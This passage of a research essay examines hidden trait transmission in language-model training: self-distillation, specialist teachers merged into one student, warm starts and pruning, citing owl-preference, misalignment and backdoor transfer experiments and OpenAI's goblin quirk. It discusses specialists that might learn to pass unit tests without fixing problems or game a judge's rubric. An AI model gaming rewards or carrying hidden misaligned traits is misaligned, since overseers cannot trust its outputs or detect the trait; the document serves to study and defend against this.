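Song and Zheng list other forms the extra context can take, including demonstrations, feedback on the student's attempt, and reusable instructions. They also note that the teacher can be a snapshot of the student whose weights later diverge from the student's. *Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (2026) uses an agent with extra context to teach the same agent without it. The method builds this context from the agent's current attempt and accumulated experience, and refreshes it as training continues.

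This setup largely favours transfer, since the teacher and student have the same weights and the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. But the teacher is a frozen copy of the student and has no trait of its own to add, so any new trait would have to come from the teacher's context.

An instruction in the context can give the teacher a trait, as the owl prompt did. A reference solution written by another model is a less likely source. Number lists in GPT-4.1 nano's prompt didn't change its favourite animal. If the same holds for worked solutions, a teacher would not acquire a bias only from having a biased model's neutral-looking solution in its context, and so could not pass it on. No one appears to have tested this directly.

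### Where these pipelines stand on the scale of relatedness

In all of these pipelines, the teacher and student start from identical weights (the first row of the scale), provided that Llama 3's sampler and student were the same size. The pipelines differ in how much the teacher could pass on. The theorem of Cloud and colleagues assumes that the teacher has moved only slightly from the shared weights, so it fits R1 least well, because R1's data came from a teacher that had been through long reinforcement learning.

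| Pipeline | What the teacher has that the student lacks | Closest experiment on hidden transmission |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling that continues from the current weights | Nothing at the start of a round, apart from the filter's selection | Numbers from an unprompted model: no comparable shift |
| DeepSeek-R1 Dev3 | Cold-start training and reinforcement learning | Filtered mathematics solutions: about 8% misaligned answers |
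| Llama 3's later rounds | Earlier rounds of post-training | Ten generations of number lists: owls in 21.1% of answers |
| Prompt distillation | A system prompt | Owl numbers: from 12% to over 60% |
| On-policy self-distillation | A reference solution or other context | None with a teacher of this kind |

No published test appears to have measured hidden trait transmission in any of these production runs. Outsiders could approximate part of DeepSeek's run, because the company has released both V3-Base and R1-Zero. They would need to find a tendency that R1-Zero has and V3-Base lacks, remove every sign of it from R1-Zero's correct solutions, and then train V3-Base on those filtered solutions. As a control, they would train a second copy of V3-Base on its own correct solutions to the same problems.

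## Specialist models that train a general model on the same base

DeepSeek taught R1 mainly with one reasoning model at a time. For its later models, the company trains several teachers, called specialists, from one base, each for a different kind of task, and combines their abilities in a single student. Several other developers now do the same.

### From one base to several teachers and back

A typical pipeline has five steps.

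1. Pretrain a base model and, in some versions, fine-tune it on general instructions.
2. Copy the resulting checkpoint once for each domain, such as mathematics, coding or web search.
3. Train each copy with reinforcement learning on tasks from its domain, often after some fine-tuning on examples.
4. Freeze the copies, which now serve as teachers.
5. Train one more copy on text that the teachers write, or on the probabilities they assign to text that the student writes.

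When one model learns everything at once, improving one skill can make another worse. Xiaomi calls this the "see-saw" effect in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) and uses specialists to avoid it.

The owl experiment follows nearly the same steps, with one teacher instead of several. The teacher and student shared a base, and the data had no visible trace of the trait.

A specialist pipeline usually meets the first condition by design, and it can meet the second by accident if a specialist picks up a trait unrelated to its tasks. Suppose reinforcement learning on coding tasks also makes a model more likely to flatter users. The code it writes might show no sign of this, and the developer would have no reason to look for one. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) treats such unknown traits as the real threat and reports hidden transmission in seven new tasks.

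### DeepSeek's models, from V3 to V4

DeepSeek-V3, which helped prepare R1's training data, had learned from an R1-type model. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes this teacher as "one of the DeepSeek R1 series models". Every R1 model in DeepSeek's later account started from V3-Base, so V3 and its teacher probably shared that base.

This is an inference, however. Of the five models in that account, only R1-Zero was trained without using the finished V3. The other four are very unlikely to have been V3's teacher, so the teacher was probably R1-Zero or an earlier model that the account doesn't cover.

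The evidence for V3.2 is much better. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) states that DeepSeek fine-tuned all the specialists from "the same pre-trained DeepSeek-V3.2 base checkpoint". The specialists covered mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, writing and general question answering. They also covered agentic tasks, in which the model works through many steps with tools, including coding, search and more general tasks. Each specialist went through large-scale reinforcement learning and then wrote training data for the final model.

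DeepSeek describes the final model as the product of post-training that followed the pretraining of V3.2's base, so the student almost certainly started from the same checkpoint as its teachers. It learned from them by hard-label distillation. Models trained on the specialists' text scored only slightly below the specialists, and DeepSeek then closed the gap with thousands of steps of reinforcement learning on reasoning, agentic and general tasks together.

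*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers two models, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion weights and V4-Flash with 284 billion. To make each specialist, DeepSeek fine-tunes the base model on examples from one domain and then applies GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.5, so training encourages the two good answers by 0.5 each and discourages the two bad ones by the same amount.

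More than ten specialists then teach one student by on-policy distillation. The student minimises

Σᵢ *wᵢ* *D*(*p* ‖ *qᵢ*)

where *p* is the student's distribution, *qᵢ* is that of specialist *i*, *D* is the KL divergence, and the weight *wᵢ* reflects the specialist's importance. This is the reverse KL, and DeepSeek computes it over the whole vocabulary, which has more than 100,000 tokens. Many developers look only at the token the student actually wrote, which is cheaper. DeepSeek found that this makes the gradients noisy and often destabilises training.

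In its description of the distillation stage, DeepSeek doesn't say which weights the student starts from. It adapted the specialist training from V3.2, and the rest of the pipeline largely follows V3.2, so the student probably starts from the specialists' base or a fine-tuned version of it. But the description doesn't rule out a Flash student learning from Pro specialists, which would not share its starting weights because DeepSeek pretrained V4-Flash and V4-Pro separately.

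If teacher and student share a base, V4 offers better conditions for hidden trait transmission than V3.2 did. The student learns from the teacher's full output probabilities instead of text. Distillation has also replaced the joint reinforcement learning that used to follow it, so an inherited trait no longer has to survive thousands of steps of further training.

### MiMo-V2-Flash and other models of 2026

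Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash has 309 billion weights and uses 15 billion of them for each token. Xiaomi first fine-tuned the base model on millions of examples, with answers written by "in-house domain-specialized model checkpoints". So the model was trained on specialists' answers before the main distillation began, though Xiaomi doesn't name the specialists' base model where it describes this stage. Xiaomi then used reinforcement learning to train separate teachers for coding, search, tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety alignment.

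The last stage is on-policy distillation, with a separate teacher for each domain. By default, Xiaomi also rewards the answer as a whole, so the student is not trained only to copy its teachers.

The order of the stages implies that the teachers and the student all start from the fine-tuned checkpoint. Xiaomi's charts also measure the coding agent's progress from "the SFT base model", the model after supervised fine-tuning. *MOPD* (2026), which applies the same three-stage method to MiMo-V2-Flash, calls the method's default teachers "same-origin".

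*MOPD* also shows why developers might want teachers of the same origin. In an experiment on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the researchers replaced the mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a stronger model with a different output distribution, and training became unstable. With a loss based on the sampled token, scores on two benchmarks fell from 51.46 and 65.31 to 45.63 and 51.56. With a loss over the most likely tokens, they fell from 51.77 and 64.79 to 0.94 and 0.42, after a collapse at around step 18.

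*Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for students with 1.5 and 7 billion weights. The students learned a good deal from siblings that had been through reinforcement learning, but little from larger models in the same family, despite the larger models' higher benchmark scores. One reason was that the larger teachers' corrections tended to cancel out. The researchers measured this by dividing the squared length of the average gradient by the average squared length of the gradients. The result is 1 if every position pushes the weights the same way, and 0 if the pushes cancel completely.

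Both studies concern skills that the developer wants to transfer. But they suggest that a developer who picks teachers for stable training will tend to pick models closely related to the student, and hidden traits pass most easily between closely related models.

Some developers state that their specialists and general model share a base. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes applying the same recipe to Gemma-4-31B-IT and Qwen3.8-27B, and in each case the specialists and the student "start from the same initial checkpoint". In *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026), the developers fine-tune one model on about 5.28 million examples and train four specialists from the resulting checkpoint.

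These pipelines differ more in their training signal than in their basic plan. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists, each responsible for its own prompts, and a student trained only on the full-vocabulary reverse KL. In *Micius-Flash* (2026), four specialists supply probabilities for their 32 most likely tokens, and the loss treats all other tokens as a single category. This signal is still rich, and similar to the one that transmitted the backdoor in *Beyond Owls*.

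The approach is now common. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 as further examples, and *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) gives Qwen3.5-Omni.

It is less clear whether GLM-5 shares a base with its teachers. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation*, list it with MiMo, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among models that go through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation. Their category includes both merging specialists and using a large model to teach a small one, and they don't specify which applies to GLM-5.

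| Model | Teachers' base | Student's start | Signal | What is documented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Probably V3-Base | V3-Base | Distillation from an R1-series model | The teacher's series; its base is an inference |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | V3.2 base checkpoint | The same checkpoint | Text written by the specialists | The specialists' base; the student's start is implied |
| DeepSeek-V4 | V4 base model | Probably the same base | Full-vocabulary probabilities from more than ten teachers | The specialists' training; the student's start is an inference |
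| MiMo-V2-Flash | Fine-tuned MiMo checkpoint | The same checkpoint | Probability of each sampled token, plus a reward | "Same-origin" teachers; the exact checkpoint is implied |
| KMed-31B | Gemma-4-31B-IT or Qwen3.8-27B | The same checkpoint | On-policy distillation | Both starting points |
| Turing LLM | Shared fine-tuned checkpoint | Probably the same checkpoint | Distillation from four frozen specialists | The specialists' start; the student's is an inference |

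### What a specialist could pass on besides its skill

The teachers in these pipelines have had long reinforcement learning, which may teach a model to exploit its reward. Xiaomi trained its coding agent in about 120,000 environments, where a solution counted as correct if it passed unit tests. For helpfulness and safety, a language model scored the answers against detailed rubrics. A specialist could learn to pass the tests without fixing the problem, or to write in whatever way the scoring model favours.

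In DeepSeek-V4's training on tasks that are hard to verify, the model being trained also acts as the judge. DeepSeek reports that this makes the scoring highly robust, but a bias in the model's judgement could then shape the answers it learns to write.

It might seem that a coding specialist could affect the student only on coding tasks, since it scores no other prompts. Hong and colleagues explain why this isn't so. They approximate the effect of one small training step on the student's predictions in any context *x* as

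Δ log *p*(· | *x*) ≈ *η* Σₛ *μ*(*s*) *A*(*x*) *K*(*x*, *s*) *B*(*s*)

Here *s* runs over the contexts in the training text, *μ*(*s*) is how often each occurs, and *B*(*s*) is the change toward the teacher's probabilities at *s*. *K*(*x*, *s*) measures how far the predictions at *x* and *s* depend on the same weights, and *A*(*x*) converts the result into log-probabilities. The context *x* does not have to resemble the training text. As long as the predictions in both contexts depend on shared weights, a correction in the middle of a program can change how the student answers a personal question.

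In the maths experiment by Askin and colleagues, a teacher that scored only maths solutions made its student misaligned on other questions, and the effect was large. The loss was much like MiMo's, but the researchers misaligned this teacher on purpose, and the student had no other teacher.

A specialist can also pass on more than a simple preference. *Beyond Owls* reports that even the ability to predict a small random network can pass through unrelated data. Sampled text had not been enough to transfer this ability, so the success presumably depended on the teacher's probabilities, which most of the pipelines above now use.

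In one on-policy distillation run, Shao and colleagues found that the 10% of tokens on which teacher and student disagreed most accounted for 74.6% of the total gradient size. This resembles hidden transmission through number lists, where divergence tokens are similarly rare and carry most of the signal.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* that distillation changes the weights less than reinforcement learning does, and concentrates the change in fewer directions. Low-rank training forces a similar concentration and strengthens transfer when data are scarce. It is unknown whether this similarity matters, because updating all the weights still leaves the student free to change in other ways.

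### Whether many teachers dilute a trait

With ten teachers, each one supplies only part of the student's training signal. The theorem of Cloud and colleagues can be extended to show what this does to the student's first step. Suppose that specialist *i* has moved by a small amount Δᵢ from the shared starting weights. The student's step is then proportional to Σ *wᵢFᵢ*Δᵢ, where the matrix *Fᵢ* records how strongly each combination of weights affects predictions on that specialist's prompts. The inner product of this step with the first specialist's change is proportional to

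*w*₁ Δ₁ᵀ*F*₁Δ₁ + Σⱼ *wⱼ* Δ₁ᵀ*Fⱼ*Δⱼ

where *j* runs over the other specialists. The first term is the original result, reduced by the weight *w*₁, and can't be negative. The remaining terms can have either sign, so other specialists may strengthen the first one's influence or work against it.

The two-weight network from the earlier example illustrates this. The student starts at (0, 0). A mathematics teacher has moved to (0.1, 0.2) and teaches on the input (1, 1), where it outputs 0.3. When it was the only teacher, the inner product was 0.09*η*. The second teacher, for coding, is at (−0.3, 0.1) and teaches on the input (1, 0), where it outputs −0.3.

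If the two teachers have equal weight, the student's step is half of *η* × 0.3 × (1, 1) plus half of *η* × −0.3 × (1, 0), or *η*(0, 0.15). Its inner product with the mathematics teacher's change is 0.03*η*. Halving the mathematics teacher's weight would alone give 0.045*η*, and the conflict with the coding teacher reduces that by a third.

Dilution of this kind works best against a quirk that only one specialist has. If the same flawed judge scored several specialists, they could all acquire the same trait, and their influences would add up. Schrodi and colleagues found that mixing data from two teachers with the same preference mostly suppressed transfer, but those teachers came from different model families. Specialists from one base have the same accidental links between unrelated tokens and a trait, so there is less reason to expect that mixing their data would suppress transfer.

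Some developers include teachers that work against unwanted change. One of Xiaomi's specialists is trained for safety alignment. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), the later MiMo-V2.5 also uses a frozen snapshot of the student as a teacher, on prompts where the other teachers would push the student towards unfamiliar behaviour. The snapshot has only traits the student had at the start, so it pulls the student back towards its earlier behaviour. Askin and colleagues used an original, aligned model as the teacher in this way and reversed misalignment almost completely.

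Repeating the cycle could stop the other teachers from diluting a trait that came from one specialist. Xiaomi proposes training the distilled student with reinforcement learning again to make the next set of teachers. A trait the student picked up from one specialist would then be present in every new specialist from the start.

### Side effects that researchers have measured

Nobody appears to have given one specialist a hidden trait and then tested whether a general model trained by that specialist and others picks it up. The published measurements cover skills and style, where side effects are easier to see.

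As intended, Xiaomi's student improved from 67.8% to 73.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, just short of its best teacher's 74.2%. Its scores also changed on two conversational tests where no teacher was better than the student's own earlier checkpoint, falling from 90.1 to 86.2 on creative writing and rising from 50.0 to 54.1 on the other. Distillation therefore seems to have changed behaviour that no specialist was meant to improve. These are single results, and we can't tell from the scores whether the changes came from hidden signals, visible differences in style or the added reward.

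Wang and colleagues measured side effects more systematically. They trained three specialists from Qwen3-8B, each on a different set of mathematics problems, and used each one to teach a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B. On standard problems, the students reached 97.1% of their teachers' average score. On harder competition problems, the students scored 8.56 percentage points below the original model, and the specialists scored 11.43 points below it.

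The students may have inherited some of these losses from their teachers, but the researchers' next test suggests that inheritance is not the whole explanation. They replaced the specialist teachers with Qwen3-32B, a larger model that does better than Qwen3-8B on most of the tests. The students still lost 2.96 points on the competition problems, so narrow training data can cause some loss even when the teacher has no loss to pass on.

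The size of the specialists' loss partly reflects how Wang and colleagues sorted the tests. They counted a test as standard only if all three specialists kept more than 97% of the original model's score, so at least one specialist had necessarily lost at least 3% on every harder test.

In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues measured a gain instead. They pretrained a model with 100 million weights on arithmetic problems of 2 to 10 steps, then made a teacher from it by reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 steps. A student from the same base then learned from the teacher on the 11- to 14-step problems. On problems of 15 to 17 steps, which neither had trained on, the student gained 76% to 86% as much as the teacher had, though these problems are closely related to the training problems.

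A developer who avoids specialists has to teach the general model the same skills another way, which can have worse side effects. When Wang and colleagues combined two or three mathematics specialists, the general model lost 11.18 points on the harder problems, while a model trained by reinforcement learning on all the same tasks together lost 15.73. The second model had no teacher to inherit a trait from, but it trained directly on every reward that a specialist might have learned to exploit.

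*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest to the case of a specialist with an unwanted habit. In its experiments, a student picked up a tendency to respond in French along with an intended improvement on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The researchers' method, liminal training, suppressed the French while keeping much of the improvement in math. The useful skill and the unwanted trait were separable at least in this case, though the researchers knew which trait to check for.

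## New models started from their predecessors' weights

Specialists and the general model they teach are usually copies of one base model, made within a single development cycle. The next model in a product line may also come from that base through a warm start, in which a developer begins training from an existing model's weights instead of random numbers. The most common form is continued pretraining, where the developer trains a base model on more text before a new round of post-training.

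Developers may also train the new model on text that the old one wrote. Cloud and colleagues warn that if a model is misaligned at any point in its development, later versions trained on data it generated might inherit the misalignment. But a later version that starts from the misaligned weights could be misaligned even without training on that data.

### How a trait survives in the weights

Further training removes an old trait only if it happens to undo the weight changes that produced the trait. The two-weight network from the earlier example shows how a trait can partly survive. Trait training moved that network from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0.2). The trait here is the network's output on the input (0, 1), which equals the second weight. It was 0 before trait training and is 0.2 in the predecessor.

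A developer now trains a successor on the input (1, 1) until it fits the data. The predecessor outputs 0.3 on this input, and the version without the trait outputs 0. Gradient descent changes both weights equally, so the successor's trait ends up as follows:

| Successor's starting weights | Data from the version without the trait | Data from the predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.2), with the trait | 0.05 | 0.20 |
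| (0, 0), without the trait | 0 | 0.15 |

In the top-left case, both weights fall by 0.15, and a quarter of the trait remains even though the successor never trained on the predecessor's outputs. In the bottom-right case, the successor gets three-quarters of the trait from data alone. A developer who starts from the predecessor's weights and also trains on its outputs sees a trait of 0.20 and can't tell from that number how much came from the weights and how much from the data.

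The top row also shows that a predecessor's data can preserve a trait the successor already has. The successor matches that data from the start, so training on it changes nothing, whereas training on other data gradually weakens the trait.

A transmitted trait can fade with further training, even when the teacher and student start from the same model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo tested this kind of pairing in 11 Pythia comparisons, training each student on its teacher's number lists. The students' preference for dogs peaked after 3,750 to 12,500 steps and then declined. By step 25,000, five models still had more than 80% of their peak transfer, but one had only 11%.

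### An experiment that would separate weights from data

The table suggests how to design a test with language models.

1. Make two copies of one checkpoint. Fine-tune the first to have a trait, and give the second similar fine-tuning without it.
2. Have both copies answer the same unrelated prompts, and filter the two sets of answers in the same way.
3. Start two successors from each copy, and give all four the same continued pretraining.
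4. Within each pair, fine-tune one successor on the first copy's answers and the other on the second copy's.

Let *T*(*w*, *d*) be how often a successor shows the trait, where *w* is 1 if its starting weights had the trait and *d* is 1 if its data came from the model with the trait. The effect of the weights alone is *T*(1, 0) − *T*(0, 0), and the effect of the data alone is *T*(0, 1) − *T*(0, 0). These add up to the combined effect in the two-weight network, but they may not in a language model. For example, if a successor's starting weights already make it name owls in every answer, the data can't raise that rate further.

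Training an unrelated model on the same two sets of answers would also be useful. If the answers changed this model much less than they changed the successor without the trait, that would suggest their effect depends mainly on shared weights.

Existing work covers only the bottom row. In the ten-generation owl chain, every student started from a clean model. For R1, DeepSeek similarly kept the text written by its best intermediate model but not that model's weights.

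### Documented warm starts

DeepSeek describes one warm start on the V3.1 model card and another in *DeepSeek-V3.2*. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a third, by Cursor, which makes a code editor. The table also includes GPT-4.1, based on an interview that links it to GPT-4o.

| New model | Starting weights | Further pretraining | Whether an earlier model's text was used |
|---|---|---|---|
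| DeepSeek-V3.1 | V3 base checkpoint | 839 billion tokens | Undisclosed |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | V3.1-Terminus base checkpoint | 946 billion tokens | Specialists from V3.2's own base wrote data; use of V3.1's text is not stated |
| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5, from Moonshot AI | A large mix of data, mostly code | Not stated for this stage |
| GPT-4.1 | Probably GPT-4o's base | An update of undisclosed size | Undisclosed |

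DeepSeek made V3.1's base model by training V3's base model further on long documents, first on 630 billion tokens and then on 209 billion. It made V3.2 from the base of V3.1-Terminus, the last version of V3.1. DeepSeek added an indexer, a small component that selects which earlier tokens the model should attend to. For 1,000 steps it froze all the other weights and trained the indexer to match the model's own attention. It then trained all the weights for another 15,000 steps.

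Both warm starts begin from base checkpoints, so the weights can pass on traits from the original pretraining but not from the predecessor's post-training. If V3 had picked up an unwanted trait in post-training, the trait could reach V3.1 only through data or because DeepSeek repeated the training that caused it.

DeepSeek gives less detail about who wrote the data. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, V3's base trained only on web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data added intentionally. DeepSeek also states that it did not intentionally include text generated by OpenAI's models in the last phase of pretraining. But web pages can contain model-written text, so V3's base may still have trained on some.

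The only training data DeepSeek mentions for V3.1 is "additional long documents". NVIDIA, which also hosts the model, lists the methods of collecting and labelling its training data as undisclosed. DeepSeek reports that V3.1's thinking mode gives answers comparable in quality to those of R1-0528, an updated R1. Training V3.1 on R1's solutions would have been natural, but we can't tell from the model card whether DeepSeek did. If it did, the teacher and student would both descend from V3's base, but V3.1 would also have had 839 billion tokens of further pretraining, and R1 would have had reinforcement learning.

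The known teachers for V3.2 are specialists, so they are closer to the student than any earlier model would be. DeepSeek also used different models to write long reasoning and direct answers, but didn't name them when describing that step.

DeepSeek gave an experimental release of V3.2 the same post-training as its predecessor, V3.1-Terminus. The two models performed similarly on standard tests and received closely matched ratings from users who compared models' answers. This suggests that nearly a trillion tokens of continued pretraining left most behaviour intact, although neither measure would detect a hidden preference.

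The V3 line probably ends with V3.2. Both models described in *DeepSeek-V4* differ in size from V3, so neither can have been made simply by training V3 further.

Cursor built Composer 2 from another company's model, Kimi K2.5. Cursor continued Kimi K2.5's pretraining in three phases to specialise it in code before reinforcement learning on coding tasks. A student made from Composer 2 and a teacher made from Kimi K2.5 would therefore share an ancestor even though different companies sell them, so judging relatedness by brand would put them in the wrong row of the scale.

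A warm start can also survive a change of architecture. In a dense model, every token uses all the weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router sends each token to a few of many blocks, called experts. A developer can convert a dense model by copying one of its blocks, *E*, into every expert. If the router gives the chosen experts weights *gᵢ* that add up to 1, the new layer's output on input *x* is

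Σ *gᵢE*(*x*) = *E*(*x*) Σ *gᵢ* = *E*(*x*)

The converted model therefore starts out behaving exactly like the dense model, including any trait the dense model had. The experts diverge from one another only as training continues.

### How much further training breaks the relation

Every step of continued pretraining moves the successor's weights further from the predecessor's. Tang and colleagues used checkpoints saved during Pythia's pretraining to measure how transfer changes with this distance. They took 13 checkpoints between step 75,000 and the final step, 143,000, paired each one as a teacher with each one as a student, and ran their number-list experiment on every pair.

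When the teacher is made from the earlier checkpoint, the student starts from a further-trained version of those weights, like a successor model built from its predecessor. The researchers built 13 of these 13-by-13 grids. Ten cover the dog preference in different pretraining runs, and three cover cats, lions and pigs in Pythia-160M.

Transfer was weak between early checkpoints, and rose sharply later in pretraining at a point that varied from run to run. The early teachers already had a near-perfect preference for the animal, so they did not fail for lack of a trait to pass on. Tang and colleagues found that a short formula describes the grids well:

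*M*(*t*, *s*) ≈ *a*(*t*) *b*(*s*) + *c* exp(−|*t* − *s*|/*L*)

Here *M*(*t*, *s*) is the gain in preference when checkpoint *t* teaches checkpoint *s*. The factor *a*(*t*) describes how well *t* teaches, and *b*(*s*) describes how readily *s* learns. The last term shrinks as the distance between the two checkpoints grows. The constants *c* and *L* set its size and range.

Suppose that, ignoring the last term, an early checkpoint has *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.3, while a late one has *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.9. The early checkpoint gives its own copy a gain of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, but gives the late one 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The late checkpoint gives the early one only 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.

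The product of the two factors explained 85% to 97% of the variation within each grid, or 95% to 98% with the adjustment for distance. The formula also explained 90% to 97% of the variation in cells left out of the fit. It worked about as well in three of four OLMo-1B pretraining runs, but in the fourth it explained only 70% of the variation in left-out cells.

Within a single pretraining run, the amount of transfer depends much more on which checkpoints are involved than on how far apart they are. These comparisons can't rule out an effect of relatedness, because every pair in a grid is closely related. Pythia models that share only their random starting weights, and so have a whole pretraining run between them, transfer far less than copies of one model.

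The checkpoint at step 85,000 resembles the early one in the example. Training on its number lists gave later checkpoints a stronger preference than it gave the 85,000-step checkpoint itself, which learned poorly from teachers in general. A trait that transfers weakly to a model's own copies may therefore still transfer more strongly to its successors.

Between V3 and V3.2, DeepSeek trained the base model on about 1.8 trillion more tokens, or 12% of the 14.8 trillion in V3's original pretraining. In Pythia, going from step 85,000 to step 143,000 adds 68% to the training done by step 85,000. Measured by this proportion of added training, V3 and V3.2 are closer than some pairs of Pythia checkpoints between which a preference still passed.

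But the comparison is rough, because Pythia's checkpoints all come from one run on one body of text, while DeepSeek moved to long documents and Cursor to code. OLMo models that shared random starting weights but trained on different text had no advantage over those that shared neither. The Pythia students also had no post-training, while a real successor may have had a lot of it before learning from an older model.

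Early checkpoints taught much better than they learned, and this gap was even larger when students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its number lists. Tang and colleagues used on-policy distillation to pass on a preference for bears, and built 33 grids with checkpoints from step 2,000 onwards. In every grid, a teacher from step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through pretraining, passed the preference to much later students. Much later teachers had a stronger preference than the step-2,000 teacher, but passed almost none of it to a student at step 2,000.

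These results suggest that an old model can influence a much newer one if the developer uses the old model's probabilities. They can't show how long a shared lineage helps, because most of the grids paired models from separate pretraining runs, and the preference passed between those too.

How strongly a teacher shows a trait does not reliably predict how much of it a student will inherit. To make teachers prefer bears, the researchers trained them on documents that mention how much people love bears. Teachers were about equally biased whether the mention came at the start or the end of each document, but students inherited far less of the bias when it came at the start. First-person documents produced the most biased teachers and the least transfer. The tests used one animal and one small model, so the pattern may not be general. Even so, a developer who measures a quirk in the current model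 may learn little about how much of it the next model will acquire.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a quirk that spread across several of the company's models, which began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4.

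OpenAI traced the habit to "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT's output. During reinforcement learning, a reward meant to encourage this personality had favoured creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, it scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problems.

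The habit of mentioning goblins spread beyond the Nerdy personality. As mentions rose in training samples with the Nerdy prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. OpenAI explains that developers can then reinforce such a habit by reusing the model's answers as fine-tuning data.

GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics.

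A simple word search was enough to find at least one route in the data, so the goblins are a poor example of hidden trait transmission. They are better evidence that a quirk can persist from one model generation to the next without anyone intending it.

OpenAI's account doesn't establish that the visible goblin examples in the fine-tuning data were the only cause of GPT-5.5's habit. OpenAI doesn't disclose there which weights GPT-5.5 started from, so the model may have inherited the habit directly from an earlier one. GPT-5.5's training also began before OpenAI had found the faulty reward, so the model may have learned the habit again from the same reward. OpenAI also doesn't specify which model wrote the goblin examples.

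OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. The filter would stop a model from learning the habit from visible examples, but not from inheriting it through its weights or through text that never mentions a creature. A model trained after both changes would help show whether the habit is passed on in these ways, particularly if OpenAI disclosed which weights it started from. The April 2026 account includes no figures on how often such a model mentions goblins.

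## Small models cut from a larger model and then distilled

A developer who wants a smaller model can prune an earlier one, which means removing parts of it, and then train what remains by distillation. A warm start, by contrast, usually keeps all of the earlier model's weights. The original model is the student's parent because it supplies the starting weights, and it is often the teacher too.

Pruning a larger model takes less compute than training a small model from random weights. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas et al., 2024) describes how NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 15B was cut down to Minitron 8B and retrained on 94 billion tokens. Minitron 8B scored 63.8% on MMLU, compared with 54.7% for Nemotron-3 8B, an earlier NVIDIA model of similar size trained on 3.8 trillion tokens.

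### How developers prune a model

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block made up of neurons. The layer outputs a list of numbers, and each position in the list is called a channel. The Minitron recipe can remove any of these parts.

1. Run the parent on 1,024 samples of text.
2. Score each head, neuron and channel by how strongly it responds. For a neuron with incoming weights *w*, one such score is the average size of *w*·*x* over the inputs *x* that reach it.
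3. Score each layer, for example by how much worse the model predicts text without it.
4. Remove the lowest-scoring parts and trim the weight matrices to fit.
5. Train what remains to match the teacher's next-token probabilities.

The last step is logit distillation with the forward KL, usually on existing text that neither model wrote for the purpose. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), on a Polish model, describes using this loss alone, with no term for the actual next token. Mistral AI reports in *Ministral 3* (2026) that the KL loss worked better alone than mixed with a next-token loss.

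Developers score layers in several ways to decide which to remove. Mistral compares the size of a layer's output with the size of its input. In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) measured accuracy on Winogrande, a common-sense test where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy fell to 50% when they removed the 16 layers of Llama 3.1 8B with the lowest individual scores, but was 59.5% when they removed layers 16 to 31 as one block.

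Pruning alone makes a model's predictions much less like its parent's. In one of Muralidharan and colleagues' tests, the KL divergence between Nemotron-4 15B and its pruned student was 6.33 just after pruning. Distillation on about 1.8 billion tokens lowered it to 0.37. The same amount of training lowered the divergence from 12.27 to 2.34 for a model that started from random weights. The inherited weights therefore help the student imitate its parent, although this test measured predictions in general and not any particular trait.

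### What survives in a small example

This example uses a block with two inputs, four neurons and one output, and omits the nonlinear step of a real block. The incoming weights form a matrix with one column per neuron.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from input 1 | 2 | 0.1 | −1 | 0.3 |
| Weight from input 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.1 |
| Importance score | 1.5 | 0.15 | 2 | 0.2 |
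| Weight to the output | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | −2 |

Each neuron's score is its average absolute response to two calibration inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1). A developer who halves the block keeps neurons 1 and 3, which removes the matrix's second and fourth columns and the two matching output weights. The surviving weights are exact copies, but on the input (1, 0) the full block outputs 1.3 and the pruned one outputs 1.5.

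Now suppose the parent acquired a trait before pruning, through training that raised neuron 1's output weight by 0.2 and neuron 2's by 1. This adds 0.5 to the parent's output on (1, 0). The pruned student keeps the change to neuron 1, so its output on the same input already includes 0.4 of the 0.5 increase (80%) before it learns anything from the teacher.

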